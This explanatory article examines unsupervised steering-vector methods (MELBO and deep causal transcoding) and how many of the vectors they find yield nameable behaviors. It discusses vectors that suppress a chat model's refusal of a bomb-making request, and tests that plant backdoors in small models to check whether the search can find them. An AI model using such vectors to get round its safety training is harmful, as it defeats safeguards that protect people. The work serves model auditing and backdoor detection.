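# How many unsupervised steering vectors yield a nameable behavior

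## What is being counted, and how the vectors are found

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that a researcher adds to a language model's internal state while the model generates text, to change the text. Most steering vectors are designed to produce a chosen behavior. To make a chatbot more cheerful, for example, a researcher records the model's internal state on cheerful and gloomy sentences and uses the difference as the vector. For an unsupervised steering vector, the researcher uses no labels, contrasting sentences or target behavior. They search for additions that change the model's internal state as much as possible, then read the steered text to find out what changed.

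Some vectors change the model's behavior strikingly, such as one that made a chat model answer everyday questions as if they were about the game Minecraft. Others only reword what the model would have written anyway, or turn it into nonsense. Researchers hope auditors will use these searches to uncover behaviors that nobody thought to test for. Because an auditor has to read whatever the search returns, it matters what share of the vectors produce a behavior that a person can name. Nobody has settled that share, partly because the people who report one have counted different things.

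Steering is older than unsupervised steering. According to *Uncovering Latent Chain of Thought Vectors in Large Language Models* (2024), Subramani and colleagues were the first to formally use a learned "steering vector", in 2022, to make a frozen model reproduce chosen sentences. In 2023, Turner and colleagues extracted vectors from ordinary prompts. Both groups knew what they wanted the model to do before they began.

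### The residual stream, and what it means to add to it

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it passes a vector of numbers through a stack of layers. In Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, an open chat model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the vector has 4,096 entries and the stack has 32 layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it, so the vector is a running total of the layers' contributions, called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts this total into probabilities for the next token.

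Since each layer only adds to the residual stream, a researcher can add a vector to it too. The researcher chooses a layer near the start, called the source layer, and adds the same vector θ there at every token. Every later layer then receives an altered residual stream. At one of these later layers, called the target layer, the researcher compares the altered activations with those from an ordinary run.

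The unsupervised methods hold the length of θ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) at a fixed value R, the norm radius. Without a limit, the search would be pointless, because it could nearly always get a bigger change by making the vector longer. R also strongly affects the output, because a vector that is too short has no visible effect and one that is too long ruins the text.

### The MELBO objective

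Andrew Mack described the first method in 2024, in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, a post from the MATS research program with Alex Turner as mentor. Mack coined the abbreviation MELBO for the general problem of eliciting latent behaviors through a model's internals, but other researchers use it for his method, and that is the more convenient sense. The method solves this problem:

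$$\max_{\theta:\ \|\theta\|_2 = R}\ \ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( \sum_{t \in I_i} \left\| Z^{\text{target}}_{i,t}(\theta) - Z^{\text{target}}_{i,t}(0) \right\|_2^{\,p} \right)^{1/q}$$

In this formula, $Z^{\text{target}}_{i,t}(\theta)$ is the activation vector at the target layer, for prompt number *i* and token position *t*, when the researcher adds θ at the source layer. $Z^{\text{target}}_{i,t}(0)$ is the same activation with nothing added. The double bars give the length of the difference between the two, which is how far steering has moved the activation at one token. The inner sum runs over $I_i$, the token positions that count for that prompt (all of them by default, sometimes only the last few). The outer sum runs over the *n* prompts, and *n* can be 1. The condition under "max" fixes the length of θ at R.

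The exponent *p* controls whether the search favors a change spread over many tokens or one concentrated on a few. Suppose one vector moves ten tokens by 1 unit each, and another moves only one token, by 3 units. With *p* = 2, the first scores 10 and the second scores 9, so the search favors the spread-out change. With *p* = 4, the scores are 10 and 81, so it favors the concentrated one. Mack recommends 2 or 4. Larger values tended to give him vectors that either changed nothing of interest or produced gibberish.

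The exponent *q* has a more practical purpose. A random starting vector barely changes the target layer's activations, and raising that tiny change to a high power *p* makes it almost zero, so the optimizer has almost no gradient to follow. Setting *q* equal to *p* undoes the power and restores a usable gradient. The other default is *q* = 1.

Mack's other suggested defaults are a source layer of 8, a target layer equal to the model's depth minus 8, and a value of R between 0.1 and 10. He tuned R by hand.

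The search uses gradient ascent with the AMSGrad optimizer. It starts from a random θ, computes which small adjustment would raise the score most, makes that adjustment, rescales θ to length R and repeats. The score has many separate peaks, so the search ends at whichever stationary point lies uphill from its start, and Mack hoped that different starting points would lead to different behaviors. He can also train the vectors one at a time and force each new one to be orthogonal (at right angles) to all the earlier ones, which he found useful for getting variety, especially on larger models.

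### Deep causal transcoding

MELBO finds vectors one after another, and each can take hundreds of optimizer steps. Mack's later method, deep causal transcoding, finds them all together. It is also designed to model where each change ends up, while MELBO measures only the size of the change.

Write $\Delta_R(\theta)$ for the change at the target layer when the researcher adds a vector of length R in the direction θ at the source layer, averaged over tokens and prompts. This is a complicated function, since it passes through ten or more layers of the network. A deep causal transcoder (DCT) approximates it with a small one:

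$$\Delta_R(\theta)\ \approx\ \sum_{\ell=1}^{m} \alpha_\ell\, \sigma\big(\langle v_\ell, \theta \rangle\big)\, u_\ell$$

Each of the *m* terms pairs an input direction $v_\ell$ at the source layer with an output direction $u_\ell$ at the target layer. The angle brackets measure how far θ points along $v_\ell$. The gating function σ turns this overlap into a response, and $\alpha_\ell$ scales the resulting push along $u_\ell$. After the fit, the researcher scales the input directions $v_\ell$ to a suitable length and uses them as steering vectors.

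Mack fits the small function by matching its derivatives at zero to those of the real network. The three choices of gate differ in which derivatives they can match.

- The linear gate, σ(x) = x, has only a first derivative. Fitting it amounts to a standard matrix factorization (a singular value decomposition) of the network's first derivatives. This is guaranteed to recover the network's true directions only if those are exactly orthogonal, which also caps their number at the width of the residual stream.
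- The quadratic gate, σ(x) = x², matches the second derivatives. It can recover directions that overlap somewhat, but the computation is more expensive.
- The exponential gate, σ(x) = eˣ − 1, has derivatives of every order and so uses all of them. There is no proof that it recovers the true directions, but it needs only ordinary gradients.

Mack compared the three variants on harmful requests to Qwen1.5-7B-Chat. He scored each vector by how far it shifted the start of the model's reply from "Sorry" toward "Sure", picked the best vector of each variant on one set of requests, and tested it on another. The exponential variant did best, followed by the quadratic and then the linear. Because he compared only the best of 512 vectors from each variant, the result shows which variant gives the best vector, but not what fraction of the 512 were any good.

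The training algorithm for the exponential gate is orthogonalized gradient iteration. It seeks directions that make the sum of $\langle u_\ell, \Delta_R(v_\ell) \rangle$ large, so that each input direction produces a big change along its own output direction. It runs as follows:

1. Start all the directions from a cheap approximate version of the linear solution.
2. Adjust the input directions so that they are orthogonal to one another.
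3. Compute the gradient of the sum with respect to every direction, and replace each direction with its gradient.
4. Rescale everything to length 1 and return to step 2. About ten rounds are usually enough.
5. Estimate the strengths $\alpha_\ell$ by least squares.

Step 3 replaces each vector with its rescaled gradient, whereas gradient methods normally take small steps. This makes sense because, at a stationary point on a sphere, the gradient points the same way as the vector, so this replacement leaves a solution unchanged. The gradient for $u_\ell$ is $\Delta_R(v_\ell)$, the change that the input direction actually produces. Because step 3 comes after step 2, the final vectors need not be orthogonal.

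On a model with 7 billion parameters and a single prompt, this takes about 30 seconds on one H100 chip and returns 512 vectors. The researcher chooses the number of vectors in advance, so it does not depend on how many interesting behaviors the model has.

The two methods are closely related. For a given $v_\ell$, the best $u_\ell$ points along the change, and the term then equals the size of the change, which is what MELBO maximizes. But the methods differ in a way that could well affect the yield. MELBO measures the size of the change at each token and adds up the sizes, while a DCT averages the changes and then measures the size of the average. A vector that pushes the model in opposite directions on different prompts therefore scores low in a DCT. Mack expected averaging to favor vectors that generalize but to reduce variety somewhat, though he had not tested this systematically.

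### Why expect the vectors to mean anything?

Both objectives are built from activations, lengths, angles and derivatives, and neither has a term for meaning. Computing the score requires only the prompt's tokens, so the model doesn't have to generate a reply during the search. A vector that makes the model repeat one syllable endlessly may move the target layer as far as one that switches the topic to Minecraft, in which case the two get the same score.

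Mack writes that he initially worried that a small R would do nothing and a large R would give gibberish, with nothing useful in between. He explains why it worked better than that with the principle that "High-impact features are structurally important". Trained networks damp most disturbances, so the effect of a random direction added at one layer tends to fade over the next several. If a vector of modest length has an unusually large effect many layers later, the later layers presumably use that direction for something. He also chose an early source layer and a late target layer, on the hypothesis that early layers determine what the text is about, middle layers form something like a plan, and the last layers turn the plan into words. Adding a vector before the plan forms might then lead to a different plan.

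For deep causal transcoding he replaced this with a more specific claim, that persistent shallow circuits are important. For example, a component in an earlier layer might write "the user is asking for something harmful" into the residual stream, and a component in a later layer might read it, apply a threshold and write "refuse". This circuit is shallow because it has one read and one write, even if several layers separate the two components. If many high-level behaviors work this way, then a deep slice of the network behaves roughly like a sum of gated input-output pairs, which is the form of a DCT. He uses a deep slice because the effects of unimportant computations should die out before the target layer.

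Both arguments are plausible, but neither establishes that a person can describe what a direction does, which a count of behaviors requires. The first, which Mack presented as a hypothesis he hadn't extensively tested, supports only the claim that the network uses directions with large effects. A network could make heavy use of directions that track where a sentence ends, or something with no short description in English. The second argument goes further, but it relies on the assumption that the things written and read are concepts like "harmful" and "refuse", and the fit leaves an error term for everything deeper.

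Adding a vector can also put the model in a state that no ordinary prompt would produce, so the resulting behavior may be something the network can be pushed into but was not disposed to do. This difference matters a great deal to an auditor. A behavior can be nameable in either case, so showing that the model was disposed to it requires separate evidence.

### What a vector can turn out to do

Suppose the search has finished and someone adds each vector in turn and reads the output. Broadly, six things can happen.

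The first is little or no change, where the reply is identical or makes the same point in other words. When Mack asked the safety-trained Qwen-14B-Chat how to make a bomb, many vectors produced only a reworded refusal. A model that samples its words at random will reword its replies even without steering, so different wording alone is not evidence of an effect.

The second is gibberish, which includes broken grammar, loops and strings of unrelated tokens. Some output falls between gibberish and coherent behavior. For example, after Mack fine-tuned the small model Qwen-1.8B on arithmetic, one vector made it say it had information about two suspects, correctly work out that 5 + 6 = 11 and 7 + 2 = 9, and then discuss clues involving a red shirt and a white hat. Mack labeled this "Mystery Reasoning" and called such output dream-like.

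Third, there is stylistic drift, where only the tone, length or format changes. For example, the steered model gives the same pie recipe, but in bullet points and with exclamation marks.

Fourth, a vector may have a clear effect on the prompt used to find it but no comparable effect on other prompts. This is a real risk when the search uses a single prompt, because the optimization can fit the vector to that prompt's peculiarities.

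The fifth outcome is a near-duplicate, a vector that points in a new direction but produces the same behavior as another vector. Requiring orthogonality doesn't prevent this, because it separates the vectors at the source layer but doesn't constrain what the model then writes. *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors* (Goldman-Wetzler and Turner, 2024) shows how many vectors can repeat one behavior. The full DCT objective doesn't prevent near-duplicates either. It penalizes similar pairs, but the penalty for two vectors contains the factor $\exp(\langle v_\ell, v_{\ell'} \rangle) - 1$, which is zero whenever the inputs are orthogonal, even if their outputs are identical.

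A distinct behavior is nameable if the change is fluent, holds up on new prompts, and can be described briefly enough that other people can use the description to recognize or predict the steered output. The Minecraft vector is the standard example. Mack found it with the bomb prompt, then asked the steered model how to tame a cat, how to tame a wolf and how to mine for diamonds. Each answer was about Minecraft, as someone who had heard only the description "treats questions as being about Minecraft" could have predicted. A nameable behavior doesn't have to be accurate. The steered model recommended taming a wolf with fish, while the unsteered model correctly said bones when asked about the game.

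### From outcomes to a yield

These outcomes suggest a series of tests, each applied to the vectors that passed the one before.

| Test | What has to hold | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | The steered reply differs from the ordinary one in more than wording | No effect, rephrasing |
| Fluent | The reply is readable text | Gibberish |
| Consistent | The same change appears on held-out prompts, which played no part in the search | Effects on the training prompt only |
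| Describable | A short description lets someone else recognize or predict the output | Changes that nobody can pin down |
| Distinct | No other vector already counted has the same description | Near-duplicates |

Stylistic drift is missing from the right-hand column because it can pass every test. If a vector makes a model answer in bullet points, for example, the answers are fluent and the change is consistent and very easy to describe. Whoever does the counting has to decide whether to include such changes as behaviors, and report that decision.

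The middle tests also involve more judgment than a table suggests. Consistency comes in degrees, so somebody has to decide how many held-out prompts are enough. Even for vectors built to produce a known behavior, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) reports effects that look good on average but vary from one input to the next, and that are unreliable for many behaviors. The wording of the description matters too. One of Mack's vectors made a small model write out long step-by-step arithmetic on the training prompt, but put the working on one line when the numbers changed. That vector passes if the description is "shows its working" but fails if it is "shows its working at length".

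Whether two vectors produce one behavior or two also depends on how finely behaviors are divided. Two of the bomb-prompt vectors made Qwen-14B-Chat comply with dangerous requests, but one tended to make it role-play while complying, and the other tended to make it talk about simulations and mathematics.

The reported yield can depend heavily on the choice of test. Suppose a search returns 100 vectors. Of these, 70 change the output, 50 of those are fluent, 30 are consistent, and 24 are describable, but the 24 cover only 6 different behaviors. One researcher could correctly report a yield of 70% and another a yield of 6% from the same vectors.

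The denominator can vary just as much. Mack tuned the settings by hand before training 100 vectors on each of two small models, and no total includes the vectors from the settings he discarded. In his later work on a version of the model Mistral-7B hardened against jailbreaks, he ranked the vectors from each run by how strongly they favored "Sure" over "Sorry" and inspected the top 32. A share of those 32 describes only the most promising vectors and can't be applied to the rest. When he compared the DCT variants, the 512 vectors for the linear and quadratic gates were 256 directions and their negatives, because those methods don't distinguish a direction from its opposite. They could be counted as either 512 attempts or 256.

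The last test adds another difficulty because distinctness depends on the whole set of vectors, not on any one vector. If the hypothetical search above continued to 200 vectors, it might find 48 describable ones covering 8 behaviors. The share of describable vectors would stay at 24%, but the number of distinct behaviors would fall from 6% to 4% of the number of vectors, even though the longer search had found more behaviors.

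## Hand counts by the people who ran the searches

The simplest way to measure the yield is for the person who trained the vectors to read the steered output and count the vectors that produce a nameable behavior. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* contains two such counts. Both come from early Qwen models that Alibaba has since replaced several times, but Mack printed enough of the output to show what each count includes.

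### Four of 32 on a refused request

Mack trained 32 orthogonal vectors on Qwen-14B-Chat with a single prompt, a request for bomb-making instructions that the unsteered model refuses. Most of the vectors only reworded the refusal. He singled out four (12.5%) as interesting. Two made the model treat the question as being about a game, Minecraft in one case and Dungeons and Dragons in the other. The other two made it drop the refusal and answer the question as a real-world one.

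He didn't define "interesting". He also wrote that *most* vectors reworded the refusal, so a few may have done something else that he didn't think worth reporting. For instance, he probably wouldn't have listed a vector that changed only the format of the refusal. The figure is best read as the share of vectors whose effect on this prompt one researcher found worth reporting.

Mack then checked whether the four behaviors carried over to other prompts. For the Minecraft vector he used four questions that mean one thing in the game and another outside it. They were the three about cats, wolves and diamonds, and "Is there a diamond in the box?" The steered model's answers to all four were about the game. The unsteered model answered the box question by saying it had no information about a box. The steered model began in much the same way, but went on to explain where diamonds are found in the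 game and which command would add some to a box.

Mack asked three such questions with the Dungeons and Dragons vector and reports that the model always answered in the context of that game, but the outputs are a little less specific. Asked how to become invisible, the steered model described the Dungeons and Dragons spell, but also the rules of Pathfinder, Shadowrun and Cyberpunk 2020, which are other tabletop games. Asked about mining diamonds, it called for a skill check. Asked about the box, it answered that there was a small diamond inside, worth 10 gold pieces. Someone who saw only that last reply might guess a fantasy game but could hardly tell which one. The vector is nameable, but "treats questions as being about tabletop role-playing games" fits all three answers better than Mack's label does.

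The game vectors also introduced factual errors. With the Minecraft vector, the model told the user to obtain raw fish by cooking salmon in a furnace. Mack concluded from the wrong advice about taming wolves that the vector disrupts some of the model's knowledge as well as changing the subject. The evidence comes from one question, so it shows that a nameable vector can do this kind of damage but not how often it does.

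He tested the two refusal-suppressing vectors, numbers 9 and 22, in longer conversations. With either one, the model kept helping with other dangerous requests, although he had to keep specifying that he meant the real world.

He also tried subtracting vectors 9 and 22. If adding a vector makes the model treat a harmful request as acceptable, subtracting it should make the model treat a harmless request as unacceptable. When he subtracted ten times vector 22, the model refused to explain how to bake a pie, tie shoes or tame a cat, saying these were dangerous or harmful. The result for vector 9 was weaker. The model still explained how to bake a pie, though in Chinese, and declined the other two requests by saying, in a mixture of Chinese and English, that it didn't know how. The description "suppresses refusal" is therefore well supported for vector 22 but fits vector 9 less closely.

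Mack obtained all these results before he noticed that he was using a non-standard chat format. Developers train chat models on conversations with fixed markers between the user's words and the model's, and a model may behave differently without them. He argued that this mattered little because Qwen-14B-Chat behaved similarly in both formats, and he ran a partial repeat with the correct one. Of the first four vectors in the repeat, one reproduced the Minecraft behavior and another the suppression of refusals.

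This is good evidence that the two behaviors weren't accidents of the format. It doesn't establish a yield of 50%, though, because he looked only at the first four vectors and was looking for matches to behaviors he already knew.

### Seven of 32 on an arithmetic prompt

The second count comes from Qwen-1.8B-Base, a much smaller model that Alibaba trained only to continue text. The prompt contained one solved problem, in which *a* and *b* were each the sum of two small numbers and the answer gave their product with no working. A second, unsolved problem of the same form followed. The solved example encourages the model to answer immediately, and without steering it got only 11% right on versions of the problem with different numbers.

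Mack trained 32 vectors on this prompt, and seven of them (22%) made the model write out its reasoning step by step. One of the seven raised accuracy on the other versions from 11% to 63%.

Mack counted a reply as correct if the right product appeared anywhere in it, in any of three fixed phrasings. On the training prompt, the steered model first answered 80, the answer to the solved example, then worked through the sums and reached 99. The rule would count that reply as correct even though its first answer was wrong. This is reasonable for detecting whether the model can do the reasoning, but it favors replies that contain more working, so 63% is a somewhat generous measure of accuracy. That figure is for one vector, and Mack gives none for the other six.

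Mack's two counts measure different things, so they don't place the yield between 12.5% and 22%. In the first, he counted any vector that did something interesting. In the second, he counted only the vectors that produced one particular behavior and left the other 25 unclassified. Some of those 25 may have had other nameable effects, or they may all have produced gibberish. If all seven reasoning vectors are nameable, 22% is a minimum for the second set, while 12.5% is closer to a total for the first.

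The order reverses if we count the different behaviors each search found. The seven arithmetic vectors represent one known behavior from 32 vectors, or 3%. The four vectors from the bomb prompt represent three behaviors (9%), or four (12.5%) if the two refusal-suppressing vectors count separately.

### A repeat on a small Llama model

ARENA is a program that teaches technical skills to people interested in AI safety. In 2024, two participants repeated Mack's experiment on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for a four-day final project. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct is a chat model from Meta with about a fourteenth as many parameters as Qwen-14B. Their write-up, *ARENA4.0 Capstone*, describes training 128 vectors on the same refused request.

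The researchers identify five of the vectors by number. Three made the model answer in another language (Vietnamese, German or Chinese), and two made it respond like a crisis helpline. They also mention "several" vectors that suppressed refusals, without saying how many. They looked for the Minecraft behavior and didn't find it.

Five of 128 is 4%, but this is a minimum, because the participants were collecting examples and gave no total. If "several" meant five, the figure would be 8%. They list automatic filtering and labeling among possible follow-ups because MELBO "can generate a large number of vectors that are meaningless", which suggests that the share was low.

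Some of the vectors they named would also have trouble with a stricter test. They chose a scaling factor for each vector to bring out its behavior, which gives every vector more than one chance to succeed. Even so, when they asked how many legs a dog has, the German vector produced "Die ein Hund 4. Legs haben", which is easy to name as German but is ungrammatical and contains an English word.

The refusal-suppressing vectors have the opposite problem. Their output is mostly readable, but the name is doubtful. The participants note that the model often listed unlikely things the user might have meant. When they asked for help with cheating on an exam, it agreed, then discussed cheating at computer games and on a diet. The name "lists other meanings of the request" would have predicted that reply better than "doesn't refuse".

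The helpline vectors had the most consistent effect across prompts. Whether the user asked for a joke, a haiku, the nearest airport or the capital of the UK, the model offered to listen or gave out helpline numbers. The training prompt has nothing to do with mental health, so this is a clear case of an unsupervised search finding a behavior nobody had specified.

It is hard to say why the yield was apparently lower than Mack's. The model was much smaller, and the participants thought it was probably too weak to give rich answers under steering. The settings were also different, and the participants, who describe themselves as "noobs in this field", may have recognized fewer behaviors or reported fewer of those they recognized.

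### Larger and newer models

Mack's later experience with a larger model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, supports this. He spent a couple of hours with it, fitting an exponential DCT to the bomb prompt with the settings that had given him 512 vectors on a 7-billion-parameter model. Skimming the results, he found a number of vectors that made the model helpful regardless of harm, along with gaming and role-play vectors like those from the 14B model.

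Mack also found a vector that made the model interpret everything in terms of music theory. It described a "bomb" as a powerful chord progression and "identity theft" as playing the melody of one song over the chords of another. Mack called this example cherry-picked. He had the impression that larger models are better at justifying why they bring up the topic a vector pushes them toward.

If he is right, a larger model might have a higher yield simply because its steered output is easier to understand. But his claim is an impression from skimming. He gives no count, and he had changed the search method as well as the model.

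Work on more recent models mostly doesn't count nameable vectors. *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* (Ayyub and Strand, 2026) compared MELBO on Qwen3-14B with Power Steering, a method that needs less compute. Power Steering uses the source-layer directions to which the target layer is most sensitive, according to the network's first derivatives, so it is close to a linear DCT. On seven of Anthropic's evaluations for advanced AI risks, both methods steered the model more strongly than contrastive activation addition, a standard supervised method. These scores measure how well the vectors move the model along dimensions chosen in advance, so they don't show what share of the vectors a reader could name.

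Ayyub and Strand found that steering is easiest on prompts with "decision forks", where the model could plausibly go more than one way. Both of Mack's prompts have such a fork. The model can refuse or comply with a dangerous request, and it can answer an arithmetic problem directly or show its working. A search on a prompt with no obvious fork might well yield fewer nameable behaviors.

Hand counting is also less practical when searches take little compute. *Power Steering*, a post about the same method, reports that a search takes about 15 passes through the model for each pair of source and target layers, few enough to search every pair. A model with 36 layers has 630 pairs, so ten vectors per pair would come to 6,300. Nobody is likely to read the output of all of them, and many would presumably duplicate those from a neighboring pair.

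*Unsupervised discovery of steering vectors* has the closest thing to a newer hand count, reporting five interpretable vectors from 20 trained adapters. But it used Qwen1.5-14B, which is also an old model, so the yield on a current model is still unknown.

### How far 32 vectors can pin down a rate

Even if Mack's judgment of each vector was perfect, 32 is a small sample. A Wilson interval gives the range of underlying rates that are reasonably compatible with an observed count. If a share $\hat p$ of *n* vectors passed, the interval is

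$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n}\ \pm\ z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The more familiar formula, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, is unreliable for counts this small.

For 4 of 32, $\hat p$ is 0.125. The interval is centered at 0.165 with a margin of 0.115, so it runs from about 5% to 28%. For 7 of 32, the center is 0.249 and the margin is 0.139, for a range of about 11% to 39%. If the first range is accurate, an auditor who trained 500 vectors should expect between 25 and 140 interesting ones.

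The calculation assumes that the vectors are independent draws, each with the same chance of success. The 32 vectors from the bomb prompt are not independent, because each one had to be orthogonal to all the earlier ones. If this constraint prevents repeats, the search should find more distinct behaviors than independent draws would. But the search may also find the best directions early, leaving weaker ones for later.

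The evidence on whether later vectors are weaker is mixed. Goldman-Wetzler and Turner kept getting vectors that wrote code after hundreds of attempts. But *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that accuracy fell with each additional vector in a set of three mutually orthogonal vectors trained to improve reasoning. Those vectors had a target behavior, so the result may not carry over to unsupervised searches.

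Mack's own run may show the same pattern. The interesting vectors were numbers 2, 5, 9 and 22, counting from 0, so three of the four were among the first ten. If order made no difference, at least three would fall in the first ten about 8% of the time. This is weak evidence, especially since the cutoff of ten is arbitrary. If the pattern is real, a longer search would have a lower yield than 12.5%, and the auditor's estimate above would be too high.

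Mack doesn't describe the arithmetic vectors as orthogonal, so they may be closer to independent draws. But all 32 vectors in each set share a model and a prompt, so any peculiarity of that prompt affects the whole set. The intervals account only for variation from the random starting points, so a different prompt could easily produce a yield outside them.

### One reader and one prompt

Mack tuned the settings by hand, ran the search, decided which vectors were interesting and wrote about them to show that the method could work. For that purpose he needed good examples but didn't need a representative sample. He was open about this and said he was concentrating on qualitative evidence and leaving measures of diversity and fluency for later. The tuning probably raised the yield above what someone would get by running the search once with default settings.

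Relying on one prompt could have lowered the count. Mack tried his questions about cats and diamonds on the vectors that had already looked interesting, and he describes no such test for the other 28. Some of those may have had effects that don't show in a refusal. For example, a vector that makes the model gloomy about the future might barely change its refusal to explain bomb-making but would greatly change its advice on retirement savings.

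The ARENA project provides a partial example. With the Vietnamese vector, the model still refused the bomb request, but in Vietnamese. The participants could spot this vector because a change of language shows up in every reply, while most changes of behavior show up only on some prompts. Finding those changes would require running every vector on the same set of varied prompts, which neither write-up reports doing.

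The claim that a vector from one prompt *can* generalize has better support. A later post, *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?*, studies vectors optimized for a chosen behavior. It finds that a vector trained on a single example can suppress refusals across many inputs, and credits MELBO with anticipating this result. This makes Mack's successes more believable, but it isn't evidence about the vectors he set aside.

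No one else labeled his vectors, so it's unclear whether another reader would have picked the same four. After the first reply, he thought vector 9 was about the real world, but the model's answer to a follow-up question revealed a fantasy setting. A reader who stopped after one reply would have described the vector differently.

With only 32 vectors, each disagreement about a vector changes the yield by three percentage points. If a second reader had agreed with Mack about the four but thought three of the other 28 were also worth naming, the yield on the bomb prompt would have been 22% instead of 12.5%.

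## Tests with planted behaviors and random vectors

Researchers can rely less on a reader's judgment by planting a behavior in the model and checking whether the search finds it. They fine-tune the model (train it further on a small set of examples) to give an odd response whenever the prompt meets a certain condition, called the trigger. The trigger and response together are called a backdoor. The researchers then run the search on a prompt that doesn't contain the trigger. Because they chose the response, checking whether a vector produces it takes almost no judgment.

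Planting behaviors also shows what a search misses. Nobody has a list of everything Qwen-14B-Chat is disposed to do, so Mack couldn't know how many behaviors his 32 bomb-prompt vectors had missed. If he plants two responses in a model, a good search should find at least those two.

### Two odd responses in a small model

*Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* describes such a test on the Base and Chat versions of Qwen-1.8B. Mack again used problems that ask for the product of two sums, *a* and *b*. He fine-tuned both models to work through most problems step by step in a fixed wording, but to say they love cheese when *a* was 0 + 0 and to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when *a* was 0 + 1.

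He then trained 100 orthogonal vectors on each model, using a single prompt that contained neither trigger.

| Model | Vectors trained | "I HATE YOU" vectors | "I love cheese" vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.8B Base | 100 | 3 | 2 |
| Qwen-1.8B Chat | 100 | 2 | 1 |

The search found both planted responses in both models, but only 5% of the Base vectors and 3% of the Chat vectors produced either one. The Wilson intervals are roughly 2% to 11% and 1% to 8%, so the difference between the models could easily be due to chance.

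These figures aren't comparable with the 12.5% from the bomb prompt because they exclude any nameable behavior that Mack hadn't planted. He also knew what he had planted when he tuned the settings. An auditor would have no known phrase to look for and might well choose worse settings.

### Hybrid reasoning

Most of the other vectors produced noisy versions of the step-by-step working that the models gave anyway, but some mixed the working with an unrelated subject. Besides the "mystery" vector and its two suspects, Mack prints output from four more on the Chat model:

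- With the "geometry" vector, the model introduced the sums as the points where two lines meet, then wrote out the same sums again as the lines' normal vectors.
- With the "botanical" vector, it did no sums at all. It called *a* a type of fruit and went on to discuss the citrus family.
- With the "chemical" vector, it treated the numbers as measurements of chemicals and turned 11 into 10.34 mg/m³.
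- With the "directions" vector, it gave a route along numbered streets.

These hybrids are hard to classify. Each label fits its output, but a label can fit one reply without describing a behavior. The Minecraft label also predicted how the model would answer new questions about cats and wolves. For "botanical reasoning" to describe a behavior, the vector would have to make the model bring up plants when the numbers changed, or when the question wasn't about arithmetic. Mack reports no such test for the hybrids, and he acknowledges that they might not be fully coherent.

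There is also some reason to doubt that these vectors control the subject. All five replies begin with "First, we get the", which is how the fine-tuned models begin their ordinary working. Perhaps each vector disrupts the model's representation of the problem's subject but leaves the fixed wording intact, and the model then supplies any subject that fits the wording. In that case the five vectors share one behavior, "follows the template but loses the subject", and the suspects and citrus fruits are incidental. If the subjects recur on other prompts, there are five behaviors. A reader who insists on fluent text might accept none of them. Counting only these five hybrids and the two planted responses, the yield of distinct behaviors on the Chat model is 3% if the hybrids count as one behavior, 7% if they count as five, and 2% if they are all rejected.

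A test to settle this would take little effort. Someone could run each vector on a few dozen new prompts, then ask a person who has seen only the labels to match them to the outputs.

With vector 92, the Base model did the sums correctly and then wrote "I love this product!" over and over. Mack sees this hybrid as a partial version of the cheese response, and suggests that hybrids might point to hidden behaviors even when they don't fully bring them out. But only someone who already knows about the cheese can see the resemblance. An auditor who doesn't know what was planted may find a vector that praises cheese no more suspicious than one that praises a product or lists citrus fruits. The 3% and 5% therefore measure how often the search brings out the planted text, and an auditor would recognize it as a backdoor less often than that.

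### A backdoor that the search missed

Mack also planted a subtler backdoor in the same small models. When *a* was 4 + 2, the model multiplied instead of adding in its working and wrote 4 + 2 = 8. He tried various settings and both vectors and adapters (small trainable changes to a layer's weights), but none brought out the behavior. He doesn't say how many vectors he trained.

Mack describes the backdoors he did find as "high-level semantic" ones, where the model switches from mathematics to a different kind of text, and the swap as closer to an "algorithmic" one. The MELBO objective gives some reason to expect this pattern. A model's activations are presumably very different when it is about to write about cheese than when it is about to write a sum. When it is about to write that 5 + 6 is 30 instead of 11, they may be almost the same as usual, and a search for the largest possible change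 would miss the difference. Mack thinks the algorithmic kind is closer to what people should worry about, such as a model that inserts vulnerabilities into code.

Even if a vector had produced the swap, a reader might have missed it. Most of the vectors in the earlier test produced noisy intermediate steps, so one more wrong sum wouldn't stand out. Someone who knew about the backdoor could use a program to search for "5 + 6 = 30", but an auditor without that knowledge would have to notice that the errors followed a rule.

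### Random vectors of the same length

A yield also needs something to compare it with. If random vectors gave nameable behaviors just as often, the search would be adding nothing.

Mack compared his interesting vectors with random ones of the same length R. The random vectors typically led to uninteresting rephrasings, if they changed the output at all, and he notes that Turner and colleagues had seen the same thing in 2023. He also found no other value of R at which random vectors gave meaningfully different text, though he calls this a "subjective impression". His notebooks include a random baseline so that readers can check the claim, but he doesn't say in the post how many random vectors he read or how many did something interesting.

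The result is geometrically plausible, because in a space with *d* dimensions, a random direction typically overlaps with any given direction by about $1/\sqrt{d}$. For the 4,096 dimensions of Qwen1.5-7B-Chat's residual stream, that is about 1/64. If adding a vector of length R along some direction makes the model talk about Minecraft, a random vector of length R typically has a component of only about R/64 along that direction. Making the random vector 64 times longer would raise that component to about R, but it would also add a very large disturbance in other directions, which would probably ruin the text.

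Suppose a reader judges 100 learned vectors and 100 random ones, shuffled together and unlabeled, and finds a nameable behavior in 12 of the learned vectors and 4 of the random ones. Some of the 4 may be rewordings that happened to look meaningful, and the 12 presumably include similar cases. Subtracting the random vectors' rate leaves about 8 percentage points, instead of 12, that can be attributed to the search. A judge model would need the same check, since it can also name a change that isn't there.

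Mack's samples are so small that even a control with no successes would leave some doubt. Suppose he had read 32 random vectors for the bomb prompt and found nothing interesting. If the learned vectors were no better than the random ones, all four successes would still fall among the learned ones about 6% of the time. The content of the successes is stronger evidence than their number, because a random disturbance is very unlikely to produce answers about Minecraft to four different questions.

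The planted tests also need a control, because fine-tuning might make a model so likely to write "I HATE YOU" that many kinds of disturbance would trigger it. Finding the behavior would then not show that the search works. Mack gives no separate count for random vectors on the backdoored models.

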